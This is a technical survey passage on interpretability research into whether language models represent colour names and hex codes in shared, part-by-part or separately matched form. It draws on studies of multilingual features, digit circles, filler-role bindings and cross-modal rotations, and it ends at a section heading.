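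It is less clear how much the languages share. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, averaged the vectors of all tokens in each sentence and compared English with seven other languages. In the middle layers of Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar that Gemma3 can barely translate. Gemma3 scored 1.2 out of 100 for Jinghpaw on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against 35.4 for German. The cosine can evidently reach 0.9 even for a language the model translates very poorly, so Wu and colleagues' subtraction of unrelated pairs matters.

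Sakajo and colleagues also linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree according to how close their vectors were, and counted the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were all fairly close to English in the two multilingual models, while the three rare languages were further away. The average can therefore match even when the relations between tokens differ. Part of the gap may come from length, because tokenizers split rare languages into more pieces. Turning a tree of 30 tokens into one of 60 takes at least 30 insertions, regardless of how the model represents the sentences. The same problem would arise when comparing "dark orange" with #FF8C00, which has more tokens.

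The English objection also applies to colour, since a model might convert #FF8C00 into the words "dark orange" and work from those. It would then lose the difference between #FF8C00 and #FD8E03, because ordinary English has no separate names for them. If the shared representation distinguishes such shades, it must contain more than a name.

### Which pairs are changes of notation?

Wu and colleagues compared many other kinds of input, and only some of them resemble the step from a colour name to a code.

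| Pair | What the two sides have in common | A change of notation? |
|---|---|---|
| "5+3" and "five plus three" | The same numbers and operation | Yes |
| An English sentence and its Chinese translation | Nearly the same meaning | Close to one |
| A comma in a Python list and the English word "and" | Both join items | Partly |
| The value in range(10) and the label "end" | The label gives the value's role, not its size | No |
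| A plain red image and the word "red" | The same colour | Close to one, but one side is not text |
| A photograph or sound and its description | The description leaves most of it out | No |

The arithmetic pairs are the best match for colour codes. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar vectors in Llama-2 and Llama-3, as one would expect if "5" and "five" are already close as single tokens. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same sum, than to expressions with other sums. But expressions with the same sum often contain similar numbers. "84+3" resembles "eighty-two plus five" more than it resembles "six plus one", even if the model hasn't computed any of the sums. A stricter comparison would use sums that differ by only one.

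Wu and colleagues then tried to change the model's answer. Llama-3 would normally continue "4=1+" with 3. They recorded the vectors at the end of number-word prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word must be "three". They subtracted the vector for "three" from the vector for "two" and added the result to the vector at the plus sign. When the added vector was large enough, the model wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90 percent of 846 sums.

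This experiment is the narrow version of the causal swap. It carries a vector from number words to digits without rotating it, and its success favours shared directions over matched ones. But Wu and colleagues intervened late, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, where the vector already largely reflects the coming output. The experiment therefore shows that words and digits share a direction for "the next number is two", and leaves open whether the model represents the numbers it has read in a common way. The final "+1" adds little evidence because it is the correct continuation once the text contains "4=1+2".

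In code, the lens often showed English words that a programmer might use to describe the next step. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and" over the token that came next. For 540 function arguments, the early and middle layers were mostly closer to the argument's role, such as "end", than to its value in the program. Adding the difference between the token vectors for "start" and "end" made the model expand calls with one argument, such as range(10), into range(0, 10) in up to 67 percent of 159 cases. The output does not contain the word "start", so simple copying cannot explain the change. But the shared content here is a number's role, and a shared representation of a colour code would need the number's value.

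The evidence for steering between languages is weaker. Wu and colleagues added the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This raised the average sentiment of the Spanish texts only from 0.143 to 0.159, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across ten runs, and that of the Chinese texts from 0.178 to 0.179. They describe the results as consistently successful, but changes this small could be chance.

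For images, Wu and colleagues showed the vision-language model LLaVA plain pictures in red, green, blue and black. In the best middle layers, the nearest token in the whole vocabulary was the right colour word more than 20 percent of the time. In another model, Chameleon, they used pictures with two colours and replaced the internal vectors for one colour with a vector built from the word for a third. At the best layer, the model named the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly in over 80 percent of 48 cases. The untouched colour is a good control because a general bias towards the new colour word would have made that answer wrong too. But tests with four basic colours can't show whether pictures and words also share representations of finer shades.

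Matching photographs and captions were only a few hundredths closer than mismatched pairs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) suggests a reason. It found that vision-language models use different components for the same task in pictures and in text, and that image vectors come to resemble text vectors only in later layers, too late to influence the tokens that follow. Copying the late image vectors back into earlier layers closed an average of a third of the performance gap between pictures and text. A shared representation can therefore form too late to be of much use. Something similar could happen with hex codes, because the model has the whole code only at its last token.

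### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Similar vectors do not reveal which steps of a computation two inputs share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a substitute model with 30 million features in place of the original's internal neurons, and followed how the features influence each other and the answer.

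Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language and selected the right word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 mattered enough to remain in the simplified diagram for all three prompts, so the computations overlapped less than the number of shared active features suggests.

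Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features for the input language changed only the language of the answer. These swaps are stronger evidence of a shared representation than overlap is, because features from English worked in French and Chinese without translation.

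The synonym swap took effect only when the features were set to about four times their normal strength, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. A swap at that strength shows that the features can control the answer, but it shows less about how much they normally contribute. The method also gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. English had a special position here too, as the default output of a multilingual representation, because the features for largeness were connected more directly to "large" and "big" than to the French and Chinese words.

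To see whether the pattern was general, they compared paragraphs with their translations and computed

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

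Overlap also increases with the length of the text, probably because the model builds up meaning from context. The September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more than first ones when they were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. If stray activations caused the increase, they should have affected both comparisons alike. A colour code on its own provides very little context.

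### Eyes in prose, ASCII art and SVG code

An SVG file describes a picture as text, with shapes, coordinates and colours. A line that draws a black circle with a radius of 5 contains no word for "eye", just as #FF8C00 contains no word for "orange". But the October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds both to descriptions of eyes in several languages and to the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face. It also responds to the @ signs used as eyes in ASCII art, which builds pictures from keyboard characters. The researchers removed all comments and labels from the code. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced model, features for mouths and noses also responded to both kinds of drawing.

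Some of these features can change what the model draws. The researchers used ordinary sentences to help find a "smile" feature, then suppressed it while Sonnet 4.5 copied an SVG smiley. The copy had a frown, or a straight mouth when they suppressed the feature at half the strength. Suppressing it had the same effect on an ASCII face. This is good evidence that the model uses a common direction for prose and SVG code, because a feature found with prose changed a curve defined by coordinates. However, Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and did not investigate how the code activates the features.

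The model may partly be guessing from context, however. A lone @ did not activate the eye feature, and SVG circles activated it only when they came after the circle for the face. When the researchers moved the curves for a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. The order of the shapes in a drawing helps show what each one depicts, but a bare hex code has no such clues around it.

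### One language in two scripts

Translations never match perfectly in meaning, which makes it hard to say how much of a difference is due to notation. Serbian avoids the problem, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other almost character by character. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, together with paraphrases and unrelated sentences, in five Gemma 3 models. The two scripts have no tokens in common. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active at the last token, and Karne measured overlap with the same ratio as Lindsey and colleagues:

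| Sentences compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, different script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If two sentences each activated 100 features, an overlap of 0.58 would mean they shared about 73, and an overlap of 0.28 would mean they shared about 44. Paraphrases within a single script or language had an average overlap of 0.54, so rewording a sentence changed its features slightly more than switching the alphabet did. Memorised pairs are unlikely to explain this, because a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other still overlapped well above chance, even though the two would rarely appear together in training text.

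The gap between overlap for the same sentence and overlap for unrelated sentences grew with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.44 in the largest (27 billion). Overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Karne used only 30 sentences and did not test whether the shared features affect the output.

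In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Hindi and Arabic, which people also write in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scripts of each language became easier to tell apart in the later layers. Adding the average difference between the scripts to the internal vectors made the model switch script while largely preserving the content of its output. Script therefore behaves much like the constant offset that centring removes before a probe transfer, with the content in directions common to both scripts.

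The model did not treat the scripts equally, though. Five units in the attention parts of the layers were enough to switch Hindi output from Latin letters to its native script, but no similarly small set of units controlled the reverse switch. When models converted words from one non-Latin script to another, the logit lens also showed fragments in Latin letters in the upper layers. The English objection may therefore apply to spelling too, with the shared form leaning towards the notation that dominated training, which for colours would probably be the name.

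Two scripts for one language are also an easier case than a colour name and its hex code. Each Cyrillic letter has a Latin counterpart, much as each pair of hex digits in #FF8C00 has a counterpart in rgb(255, 140, 0), but no part of the name "dark orange" corresponds to 8C.

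## The case that a code is represented part by part

Many tasks involving a hex code don't require a model to consider the colour as a whole. A model can convert #FF8C00 into rgb(255, 140, 0) one pair of digits at a time, and it can darken the colour by halving each channel, which gives #804600. It needs all three channels at once only for tasks such as naming the result, which most people would call brown. On the channel-by-channel view, a language model stores each piece of a code with its position and combines the pieces only when a task requires it.

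The best evidence for this view comes from numbers, so applying it to colour is an inference. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that a number's meaning depends on its digits and their places. The same is true of hex codes. The 4 means forty in 47 but four in 74, and 8C gives the green intensity in #FF8C00 but the red intensity in #8CFF00.

### Numbers digit by digit

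Levy and Geva first asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and in sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit. If the model added magnitudes with a little noise, most of its wrong answers should have been close to the right one. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 3 percent when the tens digit did and 8 percent when the hundreds digit did, so a gap of several hundred was no easier to detect than a gap of a few units.

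They then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit t, a probe predicted a point on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Here b is the base. In base 10, each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36 degrees, and 9 lies next to 0. On numbers outside the training set, the probes recovered all of a number's digits 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Base 5 reached 67 and 72 percent, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16 percent. A probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, was right less than 1 percent of the time. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but Llama's has a single token for every number up to 999, so Llama must have learned the digits in training.

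To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva turned one of them halfway round, which adds 5 to the digit. A half turn of the tens digit changes it from 7 to 2, so "375 + 0 =" should give 325. Llama gave the exact target 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and about half the results came close. An intervention that treated the number as a point on a line succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but other information about the number probably does too. Levy and Geva allow for further, redundant representations.

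Swapping neuron activity gives stronger causal evidence. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in the middle and later layers that respond to one digit position of a sum. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the neurons for the units digit with the activity recorded during 261 + 512 = 773. The model wrote 573, taking only the last digit from the other sum. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent.

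Together, these groups contained about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, so they are not small specialised modules. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which each digit of the result is independent of the others. This restriction matters less for colour because the channels of a hex code never carry into each other, so there is even less reason for a model to process them together.

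### Circles with different periods

Other researchers found that numbers lie on several circles at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the vector for a number a as a helix:

vector ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fitted matrix, and T is the period, the number of steps after which a circle repeats. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the last two. The first entry, a itself, distinguishes 8 from 108. This description is close to Levy and Geva's, because the period-10 circle is exactly the circle for the units digit, and the period-100 circle roughly follows the tens digit.

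Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. For example, to add 15 and 93 on a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 15 lies at 180 degrees and 93 at 108. The angles add up to 288 degrees, the position of 8. With a period of 100, the angles are 54 and 334.8 degrees, and their sum, after subtracting a full turn, is 28.8 degrees, again the position of 8. The linear part then only has to show that the answer is around 108.

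In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already seen both kinds of contribution with the same sum in GPT-2-XL, after training it further on addition. Some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or of all numbers with the right last digit. Together, the five strongest waves were enough to single out 108. The same network trained on addition without earlier training on text did not develop the short periods and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy when given the pre-trained model's token vectors.

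Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix matters to the computation by substituting it for the real vector. When a GPT-J prompt contained a wrong number, inserting the real vector for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. The fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. But for multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division and a simple equation, the helix did worse than nine directions chosen only to capture the most variation, so numbers have some structure that the helix misses. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found an even larger gap in a multimodal model, where intervening on the periodic directions alone recovered only 23 percent of the causal effect.

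None of these circles fits hex digits well, because hex codes count in sixteens. Separate decimal digits could still help a model process hex codes. Under the GPT-4 tokenizer rule, #FF5733 contains the piece 573. The number 573 has nothing to do with the colour, but a model that can extract the 5 and the 7 can compute the green value, 5 × 16 + 7 = 87. These experiments used only decimal numbers, so they don't show whether models represent the letters A to F in a similar way.

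### How accurate and how universal?

A number's value can be present in a token vector even when a whole-value probe fails to find it. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that matches many waves at once and recovered the exact number from the token vectors of most models with near-perfect accuracy. The value is spread over several periodic parts that the probe has to combine. A hue probe may likewise fail on hex codes because it tests for the wrong structure.

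Kadlčík and colleagues also found that these codes affect arithmetic. Their probe misread four number tokens of a small Llama 3 model: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted the vectors for these tokens to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions with these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. But the pattern is not necessary for arithmetic, since OLMo 2 32B barely shows it and still got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong.

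In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to numbers in ordinary sentences. Probes based on waves were more than 90 percent accurate in most cases, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in the number tokens of all eight models, which came from three families, but other tokens showed no such match.

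Agreement on periods is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from it at all, while the transformer scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Hex codes could present a similar problem. Web designers use some values, such as 00, 33 and FF, far more often than others, so a regular pattern in the vectors might reflect only how often each value occurs.

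Another finding by Štefánik and colleagues may matter more for hex codes, because it concerns numbers that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe on the last token recovered the piece just before it 99 percent of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. The code for dark orange has four pieces under the GPT-4 rule, and its red value is three pieces before the last. Qwen's tokenizer splits the purple #800080 into seven pieces. If hex codes behave like long numbers, parts of a code may be only weakly represented at the last token, the first place where the model could combine them.

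How the tokenizer splits a number also affects how easily a model learns the parts. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model learning to add two-digit numbers reached 90 percent accuracy 6.6 times faster with a token for each digit than with a token for each number, because with whole-number tokens it has to learn place value. With hex codes, a model often has to learn where the channels begin and end as well.

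### Parts that the model does not combine

The digits of a number are enough for many tasks because the model also writes its answer in digits, but no single channel determines a colour name. The more important evidence therefore comes from cases in which a model has all the parts a task needs and could combine them.

A model that represents the parts of something does not always combine them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-1B at the point where it had to write a sum. In one version of the model, the probes could read the last digits of the two numbers with 87.0 and 98.1 percent accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7 percent, where chance is about 10 percent. In another version, they could read the sum too, with 84.8 percent accuracy. Finding the parts in a model is therefore little evidence of whether it has combined them.

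Quantities with units are closer to colour codes, because their two parts are of different kinds. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to metres and compare them, or it could weigh two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. For close comparisons, the two cues explained 76 percent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while the converted lengths explained less than 4 percent. The second figure is low partly because lengths in close comparisons hardly differ after conversion, but this does not account for the high first figure. Changing the internal directions for the two cues also shifted the answers more effectively than changing alternative directions.

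If models process hex codes in the same way, they should make predictable mistakes when a code with larger digits stands for a darker colour. Pure blue, #0000FF, has a higher maximum channel value than the green #008000, but the green looks lighter, with a CIELAB lightness of about 46 against 32. A model that relies on the size of the digits would call the blue lighter. Errors in converting hex codes to RGB values could be equally good evidence. If a model converted #FF8C00 to rgb(255, 156, 0) instead of rgb(255, 140, 0), it would have replaced the 8 in the green pair with a 9, whereas a noisy estimate of the colour would more often give a green value such as 138 or 143.

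### Fillers and roles

To tell #FF8C00 from #008CFF, a model has to store positions as well as pieces. In cognitive science, a standard solution is to combine each element, or filler, with its position, or role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the general formula. Applied to dark orange, it becomes

vector = f(FF) ⊗ r(red) + f(8C) ⊗ r(green) + f(00) ⊗ r(blue)

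Each f is the vector for a filler, each r is the vector for a role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. In the simplest case, the fillers for #FF8C00 are 255, 140 and 0, and the roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sum is (255, 140, 0), while for #008CFF it is (0, 140, 255). Without roles, the fillers of both codes would add up to 395. In a real network, the same structure could be stretched and rotated, so that no single entry of the vector corresponds to one colour channel.

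The formula also explains why linear probes work. Multiplying the sum by (0, 1, 0) removes red and blue and leaves 140. Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, the length of a hex code. When they replaced a network's internal vector with the formula's approximation, the network still produced the right output 99.97 percent of the time.

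*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models with a method called DISCOVER. The method fits filler and role vectors whose combinations approximate a network's internal vectors as closely as possible, then replaces the originals with these approximations. If the network still gives the right answer, the approximation contains the information required for that answer. In seven language models, the vector at the full stop after a simple sentence fitted the formula closely enough for a separate decoder to recover every word in the right place.

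The most relevant test used GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and three grammar tasks. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input at every layer. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points on average, in arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3. The formula for the replacement vectors adds separate terms for the numbers and has no term for their product. GPT-OSS must therefore be able to calculate the answer after the input, from vectors that contain only the parts, which is how colour would work on the channel-by-channel view.

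The model also responds to changes in single parts. For the expression −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for 3 in its position and added the term for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 percent of the time. Across the six tasks, 31 kinds of edit succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average.

If a model binds fillers to roles by a general rule, a formula fitted without one particular combination should still predict that combination. These predictions were clearly better than the baseline for every task except, again, arithmetic. GPT-OSS may therefore store each pairing of a number and a position as a separate item, although noise could also explain the failure. If a model stored hex codes this way, it would need only 96 items, one for each of the 16 digits in each of the six positions, and it would still represent the code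 part by part.

Both versions predict that differences between codes add up:

vector(#FF8C00) − vector(#FF0000) + vector(#0000FF) = vector(#008CFF)

Subtracting red from dark orange leaves the change in green from 00 to 8C, and adding that change to blue gives the clear blue. Zhang and McCoy found that calculations of this kind led to the right sequence 99.2 percent of the time in their six-symbol networks.

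### A colour wheel from three channel values

A circle of hues in a model's vectors might seem to refute the channel-by-channel view, because no channel contains the hue. But the circle is already there in the channel values. To see it, divide each channel by 255 and treat the three results as coordinates. Every colour then lies in a cube with black and white at opposite corners and the six fully saturated colours at the other six. The weighted sums introduced earlier,

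x = R − (G + B)/2  and  y = (√3/2)(G − B)

place these colours as follows:

| Colour | R, G, B | x | y | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 60° |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 120° |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 180° |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 240° |
| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 300° |
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
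| White | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The six colours form a regular hexagon in the order of the colour wheel. Adding the same amount to all three channels does not change x or y, so the calculation is equivalent to looking at the cube along its grey axis, from white to black. The fully saturated colours in between, such as dark orange, lie on the edges of the hexagon, and their angles differ from their true hues by little more than one degree.

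Since both sums are linear, a linear probe can compute them from the channel values alone, or even from the values of the six hex digits.

The wheel can appear even without a probe. Researchers often use principal component analysis to plot a model's internal vectors along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. For the six saturated colours, the channel values have a variance of 1/3 along each of the two directions of the hexagon and only 1/12 along the grey axis. The plot would therefore show a perfect colour wheel even if the vectors contained only the three channel values. So a wheel in the vectors for hex codes does not by itself show that the model has a unified representation of colour.

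Studies of image networks face a similar problem. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) tests whether these networks encode the typical colours of objects. It converts the pictures to greyscale because a probe could otherwise pick up the colour of the pixels. A hex code consists entirely of its colour channels, so researchers can't remove them in the same way.

### What would count against the view

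The basic control is a probe trained on the channel values alone. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* by Shalev Merin (2026) describes a similar control for arithmetic. It first runs a linear probe on the inputs alone, with each digit coded as a list of zeros with a single 1. The probe's accuracy is the "copy ceiling", the most that a linear probe could achieve if the model had only copied the inputs separately. The model has combined the inputs only if the same probe does better on the model's internal vectors.

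For colour, some distinctions lie above this ceiling by simple algebra. Suppose a linear probe has to separate greys from coloured codes, and the model stores the channels separately. The probe's score is then a sum of one term for red, one for green and one for blue, whatever form each term takes. It follows that

score(#202020) + score(#909090) = score(#902020) + score(#209090)

because both sides contain the same six terms. The codes on the left are greys, and those on the right are a dark red and a teal. A probe cannot score both greys above a threshold and both coloured codes below it, so it must get at least one of the four wrong. If a linear probe reliably separated such groups on codes outside its training set, the model's vectors would have to contain more than separate channels.

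Under GPT-4's tokenizer rule, these codes begin with the tokens 202, 909, 902 and 209, each of which covers red and half of green, so the vector for one token could show whether red and green match. Qwen's tokenizer avoids this by giving each digit its own token. With other tokenizers, the researcher should calculate the ceiling from whole tokens instead of digits.

Exceeding the ceiling still wouldn't prove that the model represents colour, because a network's layers mix their inputs and can make many meaningless combinations readable. Shalev Merin therefore compares a + b with a − b to check whether the readable value changes with the operation. A colour study could compare a code's true hue with its hue after swapping the digits within each pair, which turns #FF8C00 into #FFC800. If both hues were equally readable, mixing would be the simpler explanation.

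The model must also use what the probe finds. When Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of a given city's country, Shalev Merin could identify the country from the last token with an accuracy of 0.92 or more from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole vector at that token had no effect on the answer. For colour, changing the combined property should alter the model's answers without altering the channels it reports.

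Another test is whether the model combines the channels before it is asked about colour. A question that comes after the code cannot affect the code's vectors, because information flows only forward. If the hue is readable above the ceiling at the last digit before any question about colour, that would be strong evidence against the idea that the model combines channels only on demand. If the hue is readable there only when the question comes first, that would support the idea.

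A probe's failure to find hue, however, would not confirm the view. In tests with word problems, Shalev Merin's ordinary probes identified a digit copied from the question with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27 at the last token. Probes that compared prompts differing only in that digit averaged between 0.79 and 0.88 in three of the four models, so the ordinary probes had missed a digit that was represented. They could miss hue in the same way, so a study should also compare sets of prompts that are identical except for the code.

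## The case for separate representations that match

On the matched view, colour names and hex codes each have their own directions, but a simple map such as a rotation carries one set of colours onto the other. The idea dates back to at least 2013. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), researchers that year used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between the word vectors of two languages, and later work restricted such maps to rotations.

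A model that represents a colour's name and hex code in separate directions has to learn each fact about the colour twice, unless the model itself applies the map between them. This view therefore predicts that a model may use a fact about a colour correctly when the colour is given in one notation but not when it is given in the other.

The matched view requires colour names and hex codes to have different directions but the same relations among colours, so evidence of separation alone is not enough. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activate largely different units, whereas Karne found considerable overlap between the two scripts of Serbian. But the Hindi comparison covers only units associated with particular languages, so it provides little evidence about whether the content has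 the same arrangement in both scripts.

### The same number from text and from a picture

*Beyond the Readout* tests both halves of this claim with numbers. A model can arrive at 52 from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39, and either problem can be given as text or as an image. The paper examines whether the model represents 52 along the same directions in each case and, if not, whether a rotation maps one arrangement of numbers onto the other. It also tests whether any similarity exists only because the model is about to write the same digit.

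The main experiments used Gemma4-12B-it, which handles text and pictures in the same residual stream. The four conditions were addition and subtraction, each in text and in pictures, with numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers used only problems that the model solved correctly in both formats, and recorded the vector at the last token before the answer, in layer 43 of 48.

They then looked for the part of this vector that controls the answer. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts with a set of directions, swaps the vector's coordinates along them between two sums, and adjusts the directions until the swap also changes the answer:

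new vector = h(base) + R Rᵀ (h(donor) − h(base))

The 22 columns of R here are the directions. If the base is 17 + 14 and the donor is 17 + 35, the swap should make the model write 52 instead of 31. Each condition had its own R, and these swaps produced the complete donor answer 69 to 86 percent of the time.

To see whether text and pictures use the same directions, the researchers applied the directions found in one condition to swaps in another and computed

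recovery = (borrowed directions − random directions) / (own directions − random directions)

where each term is the success rate of the swaps. Between addition and subtraction in the same format, borrowed directions recovered 77.3 percent of the effect. Between text and pictures with the same operation, they recovered only 53.2 percent. The directions overlap, but they are far from identical.

The next test carried over the change from one number to another. Let a be the change from 31 to 52 in the coordinates for text, and b the same change in the coordinates for pictures. The researchers fitted a rotation Q and a single scale α so that

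b ≈ α Q a

held as closely as possible over many pairs of sums. They then added the mapped changes to the vectors of sums outside the fit:

| Map between text and pictures | Recovery |
|---|---|
| None, borrowed directions only | 53.2% |
| Rotation | 71.8% |
| Rotation and one scale | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |
| Random rotation, with or without a scale | under 1% |

A free linear map, which can also stretch and skew the arrangement, improved on the scaled rotation by less than 5 points, so the numbers have almost the same arrangement in both formats. The match also involves most of the 22 dimensions, since it took 16 to 19 of them to reach 95 percent of the full map's effect.

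The arrangement is smaller in pictures than in text, though. The fitted scales were about 0.65 from text to pictures and 1.28 from pictures to text. They are not exact inverses because a least-squares fit shrinks both when the match is imperfect. Together they imply that the same numerical change is about 30 percent shorter in pictures.

However, rotating the directions explains only part of the rise from 53.2 to 91.4 percent. With borrowed directions, the researchers changed the vectors for pictures along directions found in text, whereas with the map they used directions that already worked in pictures and took only the numerical change from text. The search can also describe the same 22-dimensional space with differently oriented axes, so a rotation would be needed even if text and pictures used exactly the same space. Therefore, only the 53.2 percent result is evidence for separate directions,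 and the 91.4 percent result is evidence that the relations match.

### More than the next digit

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so all four conditions might look alike only because the model is preparing to write the same first digit, the 5 in 52. The model scores the ten digits by comparing its final vector with ten stored token vectors, and the differences between these ten vectors span nine dimensions. The researchers split each 22-dimensional space into nine directions that contain all the overlap with these digit scores and 13 that have none.

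The 13 hidden directions still contained the number. The researchers fitted a scaled rotation between conditions on 80 of the 100 possible answers and tested it on the other 20. The mapped vector was closest to the right number in 75.5 percent of cases, where chance is 5 percent. But 13 random directions that didn't overlap with the digit scores reached 38.3 percent, so the arrangement of numbers is spread widely through the vector.

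The hidden directions have a delayed effect. In one experiment, the researchers combined the nine digit directions from a sum with the answer 52 with the 13 hidden ones from a sum with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first, and in 69.2 percent of such cases it then completed the number from the hidden directions, 57 in this example. When both sets of directions came from the sum with the answer 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9 percent of cases. The model had computed more of the answer than the first digit and used the rest later.

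These results show that the next digit can't be the whole explanation, but the coming answer still could be. The hidden directions contain a number that the model is about to write, and *Beyond the Readout* found a very similar arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number. To rule out the coming answer for colour, researchers would have to find the match in the vectors for #FF8C00 itself, before the model has any colour word to write.

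A second model, Ministral-3-14B, also had matching arrangements in its hidden directions. The right number was closest in 93.4 percent of cases, although random directions reached 72.3 percent. This replication did not compare borrowed directions with rotated ones, so the evidence for separate directions comes only from Gemma.

### Ordinary and scientific notation

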